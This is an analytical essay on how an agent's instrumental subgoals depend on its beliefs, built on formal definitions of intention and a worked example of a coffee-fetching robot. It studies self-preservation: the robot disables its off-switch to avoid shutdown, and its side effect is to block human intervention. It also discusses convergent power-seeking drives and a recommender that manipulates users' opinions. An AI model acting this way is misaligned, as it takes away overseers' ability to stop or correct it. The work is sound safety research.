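# Instrumental goals relative to an agent's beliefs about its environment

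## Why an agent's instrumental goals follow its beliefs

An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is an outcome that an agent pursues as a means to something else it wants. A final goal is an outcome it wants for its own sake. For someone hurrying to the station for the nine o'clock train home, catching the train is an instrumental goal and being home is the final goal. Suppose the railway withdrew that train last week and the traveller has not heard. Catching it is still the traveller's subgoal, even though the train no longer runs and so cannot get them home.

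The subgoals of an agent, which may be a person, a robot or a piece of software, depend on its subjective model, its own representation of what causes what and with what probability. Whether those subgoals help the agent depends on the true environment, the actual causal structure and probabilities that determine the effects of its actions. An observer can predict what the agent will pursue by working out what would help it, as long as the model matches the environment. If they differ, the agent may ignore means that would help and pursue means that achieve nothing.

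Words such as "believes" and "intends" apply less clearly to machines than to people. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the warnings against using them loosely, so they define intention in terms of a causal model and test for it in behaviour. Similarly, saying that a robot believes its off-switch works means only that the model it plans with contains a link from the switch to its own power.

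### Subgoals that many agents share

Some subgoals are useful for many different final goals, and writers on AI risk call these convergent. Omohundro gave an early list in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

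Omohundro's standard example is a robot that plays chess. Once someone turns it off, it plays no more games, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own values. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, concluded that the robot will act strongly to prevent it. Nobody has to give the robot a wish to survive. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later compressed the argument into one conditional with two premises, that the goal is to play good chess and that being turned off means playing none. The second premise is a claim about the world, and it can affect what the robot does only if the robot's model contains it.

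The same talk gives the rule that connects an agent's beliefs to its choices. The agent calculates the expected utility of each action by multiplying the value it places on each possible outcome by the probability it assigns to that outcome, then adding the results. It picks the action with the highest total. Omohundro cites a theorem from economics that any agent must behave as if it followed this rule, with some "subjective probability distribution", or be open to exploitation. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste fuel.

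That argument gives a reason to expect an agent's preferences and probabilities to be coherent, but much less reason to expect the probabilities to be accurate. Agents in the theorem revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating on evidence, but they can only do so when they have evidence. A robot that nobody has ever switched off could hold coherent but quite wrong beliefs about its own switch.

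The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea four years after Omohundro's paper. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. People have no drive to file their tax returns, he remarks, yet filing is a fairly convergent instrumental goal, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want. He describes five kinds of convergent subgoal:

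- self-preservation, because an agent that is still around can go on working for its goal
- goal-content integrity, because an agent's later self will serve its present final goals only if it still has them
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions
- technological perfection, because better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values
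- resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project.

The second of these applies only to final goals. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely want to change its subgoals as it gets new information. The others also depend on conditions. Software that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. An agent may also be unable to acquire resources if its rivals have already taken everything within reach.

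These conditions are facts about the agent's situation, but the agent can respond only to its estimate of them. In a footnote, Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might still gather resources to count and test them repeatedly, as long as nothing else it could do has a higher expected utility. It would do this because it still slightly doubts that it has finished. If it became certain, it would no longer have this subgoal, even though the paperclips hadn't changed. In another footnote, he allows that a superintelligent agent might suspect that it lives in a computer simulation, and that its instrumental reasons could then depend on its guesses about what sort of simulation it is in.

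### Louis and his uncle

Since the 1960s, philosophers have debated versions of a story that shows the difference between what an agent causes and what it is trying to do. In Ward and colleagues' version, Louis is driving to his uncle's house, planning to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's desire to kill his uncle caused the death by making him nervous, yet we would not say that he intended to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

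Ward and colleagues draw two causal graphs of the case. The first shows Louis's own model, in which the pedestrian and the uncle are separate people, so hitting the pedestrian does not contribute to the uncle's death. The second shows the facts, in which they are the same man. Someone who had only the second graph would take the collision for an efficient means to what Louis wanted. His intentions have to come from the first graph, where the collision is an accident on the way.

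Louis's loss of control complicates the story. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, count an action as intended only if the agent could have done something else and the action was at least as good as the alternatives by the agent's own probabilities and values. They apply this to the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets the climber so much that he lets go by accident. They argue that he had no alternative at that moment, so he did not let go intentionally. Louis was arguably in the same position when his car skidded. If so, he did not act intentionally, whatever he believed about the pedestrian.

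In a variant of the story, Louis is calm, sees the pedestrian, and could brake, but doesn't because he is in a hurry to reach his uncle's house. He has now made a choice, but he still has not intentionally killed his uncle, because in his model the man in the road is a stranger. If he knew who the man was and nothing else changed, the same decision not to brake could become the killing he set out to commit.

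Predicting what an agent will pursue requires using the agent's own probabilities, however careless its beliefs are. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also use the agent's own probabilities to determine intention, but questions about blame can call for different ones. A driver who has had several bottles of beer may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may sincerely think a drug harmless because he was too lazy to read its warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not let either man's own estimate decide how much blame he bears. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he should have had.

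### Means that would help and means an agent will pursue

Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence combines two claims. The first is that attaining certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad names these claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and he denies that the second simply follows from the first. He cites the philosopher Gallow as a precedent for treating them separately. Gallow interprets Bostrom as saying that certain means are worth pursuing for a wide range of ends, which leaves open whether a given agent will pursue them.

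Thorstad objects that agents have several goals at once and will not always sacrifice the rest to one. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He is criticizing the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, along with the mathematical theorems offered to support it. He says that even Goal Pursuit is too weak for that argument, whose defenders must show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

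This point is about values and would apply even to an agent that knew everything. False beliefs create a further gap between the two claims, even for an agent with a single goal. Thorstad does not argue for this gap. He comes closest when he remarks in passing that people who refrain from seeking world domination do so partly because they expect to fail.

A little notation shows where the gap lies. Suppose an agent is considering an extra step on the way to its goal. Let *V* be the value it places on reaching the goal and *c* the cost of the step in the same units. Let *p*₁ be the probability of reaching the goal with the step and *p*₀ the probability without it. The step is worth taking when

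(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *c*.

For Goal Realization, a step helps if *p*₁ − *p*₀ is greater than zero in the true environment. Goal Pursuit requires the whole inequality to hold with the probabilities in the agent's subjective model. No matter how strongly an agent wants its goal, it can still skip a helpful step if its model assigns *p*₁ and *p*₀ the same value. It can also spend resources on a step for which the true difference is zero.

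Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons, other things being equal, though he mainly has a hypothetical superintelligence in mind. This is plausible, and it means that mistakes about these reasons should matter most for limited agents. But an agent can reason well and still lack the facts, and it can have good reasons, by its own lights, for not looking for them. In the standard account, summarised by Bostrom, the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decision made with it minus the expected value of the best decision made without it. Information that an agent knows will never affect its decisions has no value to it. The agent has to work this out from the probabilities it already has. If it is wrongly certain that its off-switch is disconnected, it will see no value in testing the switch and will not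 spend even a little effort on a test, and reasoning better from the same certainty will not change that.

The two gaps can also produce the same behaviour. A machine may leave its off-switch alone because it values being under human control, which is Thorstad's kind of reason, or because it doesn't know what the switch does. The difference would show once the machine learned this.

### A robot that fetches coffee

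Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. It must get beans, operate an espresso machine, and stay switched on until it has the coffee, which may mean resisting someone who tries to turn it off. Getting coffee is the final goal, and the rest are subgoals. Roughly, a step is an intended means if the robot would skip it when its result was guaranteed anyway. Suppose the robot can, with some effort, disable its off-switch before it starts, and a person nearby may well press the switch before the coffee is ready.

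The robot can go wrong in three ways. It may have a wrong model of beans, machines or people, with a link missing or a probability badly off. It may have a short planning horizon, which is the number of steps ahead it considers when choosing. If disabling the switch takes effort now and the coffee arrives after the last step it considers, the robot sees effort and no benefit, even though its picture of the switch is accurate. Or it may misunderstand the off-switch, for instance by believing that a press only pauses it and that it will finish the errand afterwards. This third mistake is strictly also an error in the model, but it deserves separate attention because staying switched on is the convergent subgoal that would bring an agent most directly into conflict with the people in charge of it.

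A mistaken belief can remove a subgoal. If the switch works but the robot's model has no link from the switch to its own power, the robot will see no reason to disable it. Disabling the switch would in fact raise the chance of coffee by enough to justify the effort. In the robot's model, though, it would take effort without changing that chance, so the robot leaves the switch alone, which an onlooker might mistake for obedience.

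A false belief can also create a useless subgoal. The espresso machine's hopper is full of beans, but the robot believes it is empty and goes out for more. Getting beans is still an instrumental goal, since the robot would stay in the kitchen if it thought the hopper was full, but the trip doesn't make coffee more likely. Someone who knew the hopper was full and saw the robot return with another bag might conclude that it valued beans for their own sake.

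An error in an agent's beliefs affects its instrumental goals when it changes whether the estimated benefit of a step exceeds what the agent gives up by taking it. Many errors don't do this. For example, if the robot somewhat overestimates how likely the person is to press the switch, the inequality may come out the same way as it would with the correct figure, and the robot adopts the same subgoal.

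### The order of work

To find out which subgoals an agent has, and which of them it owes to a mistake, work in this order.

1. Write down the agent's model. Set out the causes, probabilities and options as the agent represents them, how far ahead it looks, and what it values. Ward and colleagues point out that the same kind of causal graph can stand for an agent's view of the world or for the world itself, so draw the true environment separately and label both.

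2. Test the subgoal in that model. Ask whether the agent would still take the step if the result were certain without it. One check comes first and is quick: Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome it believes it cannot influence.

3. Vary the suspected error. Correct one belief, hold the agent's values and its other beliefs fixed, and run the test again. If the coffee robot starts to protect its switch once its model includes the missing link, ignorance was what had kept it from doing so. If it still leaves the switch alone, look at its other beliefs, its planning horizon or its values.

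4. Check against behaviour. It is difficult to inspect the causal models of real AI systems, which is why Ward and colleagues also offer a test that uses behaviour alone: guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They state that the inference assumes a causal picture shared by the observer and the agent. A false belief breaks exactly that assumption, so use the behaviour to check the model from the first step, and be ready to redraw it.

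## How to test whether a subgoal is intended in the agent's own model

Ward and colleagues introduce their definition of intention with the example of Alice, who waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop watering them, which suggests that growth is her reason for watering. It is harder to tell what an agent intends when it is unsure what will happen or acts for several reasons at once, so they state the definition inside a structural causal influence model, a causal graph in which one variable is the agent's decision and one or more others measure how well things turn out for it.

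### Building the model

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set out the parts of such a model. To test an agent's intentions, fill in each part as the agent itself represents it. For the coffee robot the parts are:

- The decision, *D*. The robot either goes straight to the espresso machine or disables its off-switch first.
- The chance variables. *P* is whether the person nearby presses the switch, *S* is whether the robot stays on until the coffee is ready, and *C* is whether it gets the coffee.
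- The utility variables, whose values the agent adds up. Coffee is worth 1 and no coffee is worth 0. Disabling the switch costs 0.1.
- The arrows. *D* and *P* both point to *S*, *S* points to *C*, and *C* points to the value of the coffee. *D* also points to the cost of disabling.
- The functions. Each variable except the decision has a function that gives its value from the variables pointing to it and from a random background factor of its own. The function for *S* gives "off" if the person presses a switch that still works, and "on" otherwise.
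- The probabilities of the background factors. The robot believes that the person will press the switch with probability *q*.

All the randomness in the model comes from the background factors. A setting gives each of these factors a value. Given a setting and the agent's policy, the functions determine everything else. In the robot's model, only the factor behind *P* varies, so there are two settings, one where the person presses the switch and one where nobody does.

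A policy gives the agent's action for each possible observation. An arrow into the decision would show something the agent can observe before it chooses. The robot's decision has no such arrow, so its only policies are to go straight every time or to disable the switch every time. (Mixing the two at random would do no better than the better of them.) If the robot could see a press coming, it would disable the switch only then and expect 1 − 0.1*q*.

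| Policy | Utility if the person presses (probability *q*) | Utility if nobody presses (probability 1 − *q*) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0 | 1 | 1 − *q* |
| Disable the switch first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The robot disables the switch when 0.9 is more than 1 − *q*, that is, when *q* is more than 0.1. This calculation doesn't use the true chance of a press.

### The definition

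The simplest version of the test covers a single outcome. An agent intended its action to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not set the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still set the fire if he learned that the car would be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

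An agent may also need several reasons before it acts. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these would be enough alone. Guaranteeing her one of them in advance might not stop her from giving, so the test has to guarantee a group of outcomes together. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list. The test excludes this from her intentions by requiring every outcome in the group to be necessary.

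Finally, an agent can intend an outcome in some settings and not in others. For example, a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to their east or their west. He intends them to go east only in settings where the mines are in the east. In some settings his signal never arrives and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it happens to head for the mines, he did not intentionally cause that, because it would have gone there whatever he did. So the test must guarantee an outcome in some settings and leave it unchanged in the rest. Ward and colleagues use a contextual intervention, which replaces a variable's function in a chosen set of settings and keeps the original function everywhere else.

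Their Definition 6 combines these ideas. Let π be the policy the agent follows, let REF(π) be a set of reference policies it could have followed instead, and let EU(π) be the expected total utility of π in the agent's own model. Let **Y** be a set of variables. For each variable *Y* in **Y**, let *w*(*Y*) be a set of settings, and let **W** be the collection of these sets. Then EU(π′; **Y**, **W**) is the expected utility of another policy π′ when each variable *Y* is fixed, in the settings in *w*(*Y*), to the value it would have had under π.

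The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables **O** in setting *e* if there are some **Y** and **W** for which:

1. **Y** contains **O**, and *e* belongs to *w*(*O*) for every variable *O* in **O**;
2. some π′ in REF(π) satisfies EU(π) ≤ EU(π′; **Y**, **W**);
3. no smaller choice of **Y**, or of any *w*(*Y*), satisfies that inequality.

The test compares the agent's action with an alternative it could have taken, supposing that the alternative also produced some of the action's results. If the alternative would then be at least as good, those results were the agent's reason for its choice. Condition 3 removes any results that were not needed to make the alternative as good, which excludes side effects.

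### Testing the coffee robot

If *q* is 0.3, disabling the switch is worth 0.9 and going straight is worth 0.7, so the robot disables the switch. To test whether it does this in order to stay on, we use going straight as the reference policy and hold *S* at "on", the value it has when the robot disables the switch, in different sets of settings.

| Settings in which *S* is held at "on" | Expected utility of going straight | At least 0.9? | Smallest set that works? |
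|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | No | |
| Nobody presses | 0.7 | No | |
| The person presses | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Both | 1 | Yes | No |

The robot therefore intends to stay on in the setting where the person presses the switch. It does not intend to stay on in the other setting, because there it would have stayed on whatever it did. The same calculation with *C* in place of *S* shows that it also intends to get the coffee in the setting where the person presses the switch.

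Now suppose that *q* is 0.05. Going straight is worth 0.95 and disabling the switch is worth 0.9, so the robot goes straight, and disabling becomes the reference policy. Giving *S* the values it has when the robot goes straight cannot make disabling worth more, because the robot is on under both policies if nobody presses, and *S* becomes "off" and the coffee is lost if the person presses. So the robot does not intend to stay on, although it expects to be on 95 per cent of the time. It intends to save effort. If disabling the switch took no effort in the setting where nobody presses, disabling would be worth 0.995, more than going straight.

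The answer can depend on how finely the model divides the settings. Suppose *q* is again 0.3, but now either Ann or Ben might press the switch, Ann with probability 0.25 and Ben with probability 0.05, and never both. Keeping the robot on when Ann presses raises the value of going straight to 0.95, which is already enough. Keeping it on when Ben presses raises that value only to 0.75. Including both settings violates condition 3, because Ann's alone is enough. Under Definition 6, the robot therefore intends to stay on if Ann presses the switch but not if Ben does. This seems to be an artefact of the definition, because the robot has the same reason to stay on in either case. When a model contains several versions of the same event, it is safer to treat them as one setting.

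### Choosing the reference policies

The result of Definition 6 can depend on which reference policies the person applying it chooses. For example, the robot might also have the option of doing nothing, which carries no penalty and brings no coffee. If disabling the switch at *q* = 0.3 is compared only with this option, the test no longer finds an intention to stay on, because staying on is worth nothing to an idle robot. The test now finds an intention to get coffee in both settings, because guaranteed coffee would make idling worth 1.

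Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduced reference sets of this kind in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, where they give a similar example. A man chooses a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend over one that pays the same and would have pleased his parents. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

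The reference set can include the default action, such as doing nothing, and what society would regard as the moral choice. For finding subgoals, it is more useful to compare the agent's plan with a policy that skips the step in question but otherwise follows the plan. For the robot, that policy is going straight to the machine.

### What the agent must believe it can influence

Some candidate subgoals can be ruled out before any calculation. Ward and colleagues prove (Theorem 7) that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model. In Halpern's sense of the term, a decision is an actual cause of an outcome, roughly, if both occur and the outcome would not have occurred with a different decision, holding some other facts fixed if necessary.

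The proof relies on condition 3. Suppose an outcome in some setting would be the same under the agent's policy and under the reference policy. Then securing it in that setting changes nothing, so a smaller set of settings would do just as well, and condition 3 excludes it. This reasoning is sound when the test secures one variable at a time, as it does for the robot. When it secures several together, fixing one of them may disturb another, and the proof does not discuss that possibility. (Ward and colleagues call this result Theorem 10 in the conference version of the paper, where the later results also have different numbers.)

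By Corollary 8, if an outcome in a given setting is the same under every policy, the agent does not intentionally cause it there with any policy. For example, the robot stays on under every policy when nobody presses, so it does not intentionally cause itself to stay on in that setting.

Theorems 10 and 11 turn the idea into a check on the graph. According to Theorem 10, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that outcome's variable, to something it values. Otherwise, the agent either cannot influence the outcome or has no reason to bring it about. Bob's fire has an arrow to Alice's car, but no arrow runs from the car to anything Bob wants, so he cannot intend the fire's effect on the car. In the robot's graph, a chain runs from *D* through *S* and *C* to the value of coffee, so the robot may intend to stay on. No arrow runs from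 *D* to *P*, so it cannot intend to stop the person from pressing the switch, however much it would gain.

Theorem 11 is a partial converse. For any graph with such a chain, some choice of functions and probabilities gives an agent that intends the outcome. Ward and colleagues construct one by letting each variable on the chain follow the one before it, so that the agent's whole utility depends on its decision through that chain. The theorem does not imply that every agent with that graph has the intention. The coffee robot has the same graph at *q* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.3, but it intends to stay on only at 0.3. An agent whose graph has no such chain does not intend the outcome, but if there is a chain, the test still requires a calculation using the agent's functions and probabilities.

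### A restart and a dummy switch

Changing an arrow can have a much larger effect than changing a probability. Suppose the robot believes that if someone switches it off, someone will later restart it and it will finish the job. In its model, coffee now arrives whether or not it stays on, so the arrow from *S* to *C* disappears. Going straight is worth 1 and disabling the switch is still worth 0.9. The robot leaves the switch alone even if it is certain that the person will press it. *S* still depends on its decision but no longer leads to anything it values, so by Theorem 10 it cannot intend to stay on. (This assumes that late coffee is as good as prompt coffee. If delay has a cost, *S* needs an arrow to that cost, and the robot may again have a reason to stay on.)

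If the belief is false and nobody will restart the robot, it misses the useful subgoal of disabling the switch. If the true chance of a press is 0.3, the robot gets 0.7 on average by going straight, but would have gotten 0.9 by disabling the switch.

Suppose the robot has its original model, with *q* at 0.3, but the switch is really a dummy connected to nothing. The robot disables the switch and ends up with 0.9. It would have had 1 if it had gone straight, since pressing a dummy switch stops nothing. The calculation in its own model is the same as before, so it still intends to stay on in the setting where the person presses the switch, even though this subgoal is useless.

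An observer who ran the test with the true graph would wrongly conclude, by Corollary 8, that the robot could not intend to stay on, because that graph has no arrow from the decision to *S*. Theorem 7 also guarantees only that the decision causes the outcome in the agent's model, not that it causes anything in fact.

Criminal law treats mistaken agents similarly. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) surveys how courts, mainly in England, decide what a person intended. Ashton notes that people can intend impossible things if they think them possible, and that this has been the position in the United Kingdom since the Criminal Attempts Act of 1981. Earlier, in *DPP v Smith* (1960), the court judged intent by what a reasonable person would expect rather than by what the accused expected. It held that a foreseeable result was intended if it was a natural consequence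 of the action. That position did not last long because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

### Intending the best outcome

Definition 6 builds on the work of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who use two notions. The first is that an agent intends to affect a variable if some reference action would be at least as good as the agent's action once the variable was guaranteed to have the value that the agent's action would give it. As in Definition 6, other variables may also need to be guaranteed their values, provided that every variable in the group is necessary. The second is that an agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, considers that value possible given its action, and expects no other possible value to be better for it. Ward and colleagues keep the main idea of the first notion and replace the second.

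They explain why with an example of a system that recommends videos. Its user prefers comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the system knows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and the user watches anything that is addictive or matches the preference. The system's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise, so it can get 1 either by matching the preference or by always showing addictive content.

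Suppose the system always shows addictive content, and compare this with always showing comedy, which earns 0.5 because users who prefer drama switch off. If those users were guaranteed to watch, always showing comedy would earn 1, so when the user prefers drama, the system intends to make them watch. Comparing with always showing drama gives the same result for users who prefer comedy. Comparing with the helpful policy of matching preferences does not reveal this intent, because that policy already does as well as showing addictive content, even with no outcome guaranteed. This is another reason to choose the reference set carefully.

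Next, suppose that the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, and that the system has no influence over this but gets its best possible outcome when it happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition ties intention to the best possible outcome, so the system intends viewing only when the user is asleep, and does not intend the ordinary viewing that it chose its policy to produce. Under Definition 6, the system does intend ordinary viewing in the cases where its choice makes the difference, and by Corollary 8 it does not intend viewing by a sleeping user.

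This is a good reason to prefer Definition 6 for finding subgoals, since a subgoal is something an agent tries to influence. Ward and colleagues also show that the two approaches agree at a coarser level. If an agent intends to affect a variable in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, it intentionally causes at least one of that variable's outcomes in the new sense.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that it sounds odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win five million dollars, and that "hopes" is a better word. They suggest that in such cases it may make sense to count all the reasonably good outcomes, not just the best one. Ashton's legal examples indicate that intent requires no minimum probability. An assassin who kills his target intended to do so even if he fired from so far away that he would probably miss. Definition 6 follows the law here, since an outcome needs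 only some chance of occurring in the agent's model.

The two definitions also share some weaknesses. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student can study, which lowers her utility by 1, to get good grades, which raise it by 10. Good grades will also bring her a job, which adds another 10. Intuitively, she intends to get both. But if she were guaranteed good grades, she would get the job too and have no reason to study. The grades alone are therefore enough to explain why she studies, and the minimality condition excludes the job. Definition 6 has the same condition and gives the same result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix the example by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, which separates the grades as a means from what she enjoys about having them. The job then counts as intended.

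Whether a subgoal counts as intended can depend on which variables the model includes, as a version of the trolley problem shows. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person at the lever intends the collision but not the death, whereas if one variable stands for both, that person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable suits someone who cannot imagine the man surviving the collision. A model used to find an agent's subgoals should therefore separate two events only if the agent distinguishes them.

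### Incentives and intentions

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive, a notion close to intention that answers a slightly different question. Suppose an agent could use its decision to influence one variable without any of the decision's other effects. Would this change its expected utility? In their definition, *X*(*d*) is the value that *X* would take under decision *d*. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, some *d* makes

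EU(optimal policy with *X* set to *X*(*d*)) ≠ EU(optimal policy),

given whatever the agent has observed when it decides.

The coffee robot at *q* = 0.05 shows how an instrumental control incentive differs from intention. Its optimal policy is to go straight, which is worth 0.95. If it goes straight but *S* takes the value it would have had with the switch disabled, the robot always stays on, avoids the loss from disabling the switch, and gets 1. Since 1 differs from 0.95, it has an instrumental control incentive on staying on. But it does not intend to stay on, because disabling the switch would lose more value than staying on would add. At *q* = 0.3 it has both the incentive and the intention. If it believes in the restart, it has neither.

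Everitt and colleagues distinguish an instrumental control incentive from value of control, an older idea in decision analysis. A variable has value of control if the agent would gain from being able to set it, whether or not the agent's decision can affect it. Whether the person presses the switch has value of control for the robot, because the robot could guarantee coffee if it were able to set that variable to "no press". But the robot has no instrumental control incentive on that variable, because its choice between its two options does not affect what the person does.

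A graph allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to a utility, the same condition as in Theorems 10 and 11. This match shows that incentives and intentions are possible in the same graphs. Ward and colleagues take it to show that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals, but incentives and intentions can differ once the numbers are filled in, as they do at *q* = 0.05. An incentive on a variable is therefore weak evidence that an agent will act on it.

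The graph is most useful when a designer knows which arrows are present but not how likely or large the effects are. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts change the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's original preferences. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward, which removes the incentive. They acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives and that it requires knowing the causal links. If the agent's model is mistaken, the designer needs to know which links the agent believes exist.

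### Limits of the definition

Definition 6 covers a single decision. Ward and colleagues consider this enough for many systems, because choosing a whole policy in advance can count as one decision even if it covers many later actions. They leave models with several decisions to future work. Everitt and colleagues have the same restriction, but they mention that an analyst can sometimes reduce several decisions to one by assuming how the agent will act later. For the coffee robot, this means treating fetching beans, working the machine and dealing with the switch as one plan. The simplification is less suitable for an agent that reconsiders at every step.

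The minimality condition can also take a lot of computation to check, since there may be many sets of variables to try. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspect that deciding what an agent intends under their definition is intractable in general. They add that usually only a few outcomes matter to an agent, which keeps the problem manageable in practice.

The other main limit is that the definition covers only direct intent, the outcomes that an agent aims at. Ashton drew up seven requirements for a definition of intent that could apply to algorithms in a legal setting. As Ward and colleagues summarise them, they are:

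- The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result.
- A directly intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely.
- The agent's own view decides what is foreseeable and what causes what.
- Whether the agent intended a result does not depend on whether it succeeded.
- If the agent intends a final result, it also intends the intermediate results that are necessary for it.
- An agent can indirectly intend a side effect that it does not want.
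- An agent can intend the results of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions.

Ward and colleagues say that their definition meets all of these except the one on side effects. For commitment, they argue that an agent which chooses a policy has already settled its later actions. This argument depends on the restriction to one decision. On intermediate results, Ashton cites a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, since he used the bribe as a means of exposing corruption.

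Lawyers use the term "oblique intention" for side effects that a person foresees but does not aim at. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die. In England, that knowledge can be enough to convict him of murder. Under Definition 6, he intends to get the money and to destroy the plane as a means to it, but not to kill the passengers. This omission is serious if the purpose is to find dangers, because Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm more often through side effects than by aiming at it.

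The coffee robot's plan has a side effect of this kind. Once the robot has disabled its switch, the person can no longer use the switch to stop it for any other reason, such as a spill of boiling water. The robot may foresee this side effect, but if nothing the robot values depends on it, the test for direct intent leaves it out. Anyone checking the plan therefore needs a separate list of the side effects the robot foresees. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) offers a formal way to include them by adding a definition of oblique intent to two earlier counterfactual accounts of intent. Applying this definition does not require knowing the agent's utility function.

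## Mistakes about causes, options and other agents

An agent's subjective model can have wrong numbers, wrong causal links or a wrong list of options. In a parameter error, the model has the right links but wrong probabilities or sizes. The coffee robot might know that an empty hopper means no coffee but misjudge how often the hopper is empty. In a structural error, the model lacks a real link, variable or option, or contains one that does not exist. A missing option is particularly hard to notice, because the agent cannot compare its plan with an alternative that its model leaves out.

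### What a wrong number does

Suppose the off-switch plays no role and fetching more beans lowers the robot's utility by 0.1. If the robot assigns probability *r* to the hopper being empty, going straight to the machine is worth 1 − *r* and fetching beans first is worth 0.9, so the robot fetches beans when *r* is more than 0.1.

If the true probability is 0.3, any estimate above 0.1 leads to the right choice. With an estimate of 0.05, the robot goes straight and gets 0.7 on average instead of 0.9. If the true probability is 0.05 and the robot's estimate is 0.3, it fetches beans and gets 0.9 on average instead of 0.95. In the earlier notation, an error that changes the decision reduces the agent's expected value by the difference between (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* and *c*, using the true probabilities. If the agent takes a useless step by mistake, it loses at most *c*, which is 0.1 here, as long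 as the step itself does no harm. If it leaves out a useful step, it can lose up to *V* − *c*, which is 0.9. The agent can therefore lose more by overlooking a means than by believing in a useless one, although the useless one may be worse for the people around it if it gets in their way.

A wrong probability can also stop the robot from checking the hopper. Suppose the robot can open the lid and look, which lowers its utility by 0.02, and then fetch beans only if the hopper is empty. The gain from looking, before subtracting the 0.02, is the smaller of 0.9*r* and 0.1(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.3 the gain is 0.07, so the robot looks. At *r* = 0.01 it is 0.009 and at *r* = 0.95 it is 0.005, so the robot acts without looking. Overconfidence in either direction therefore removes the subgoal of gathering information that could have revealed the overconfidence.

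### Errors that remove, create or redirect a subgoal

The table gives one false belief of each kind for three convergent subgoals, with the truth in brackets.

| Subgoal | Removes it | Creates it | Redirects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining resources | The hopper is full. (It is empty.) | The hopper is empty. (It is full.) | The beans are in the pantry. (They are in the cellar.) |
| Keeping its current goals | A new program will not change what the robot fetches. (It will.) | A clock update will change what the robot fetches. (It will only reset the clock.) | The memory card holds the robot's goal. (The main processor holds it.) |
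| Gathering information | The machine certainly works. (It often breaks down.) | The colour of the cups shows whether the machine works. (It does not.) | The light on the machine shows whether there are beans. (It shows whether there is water.) |

When an error redirects a subgoal, the agent keeps the same purpose but pursues it in the wrong place. The robot that goes to the pantry does so to get beans, and would skip the trip if it were guaranteed beans. The robot that guards its memory card does so to protect its goal, even though someone could change the goal without touching the card.

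### A dieter who treats a symptom as a cause

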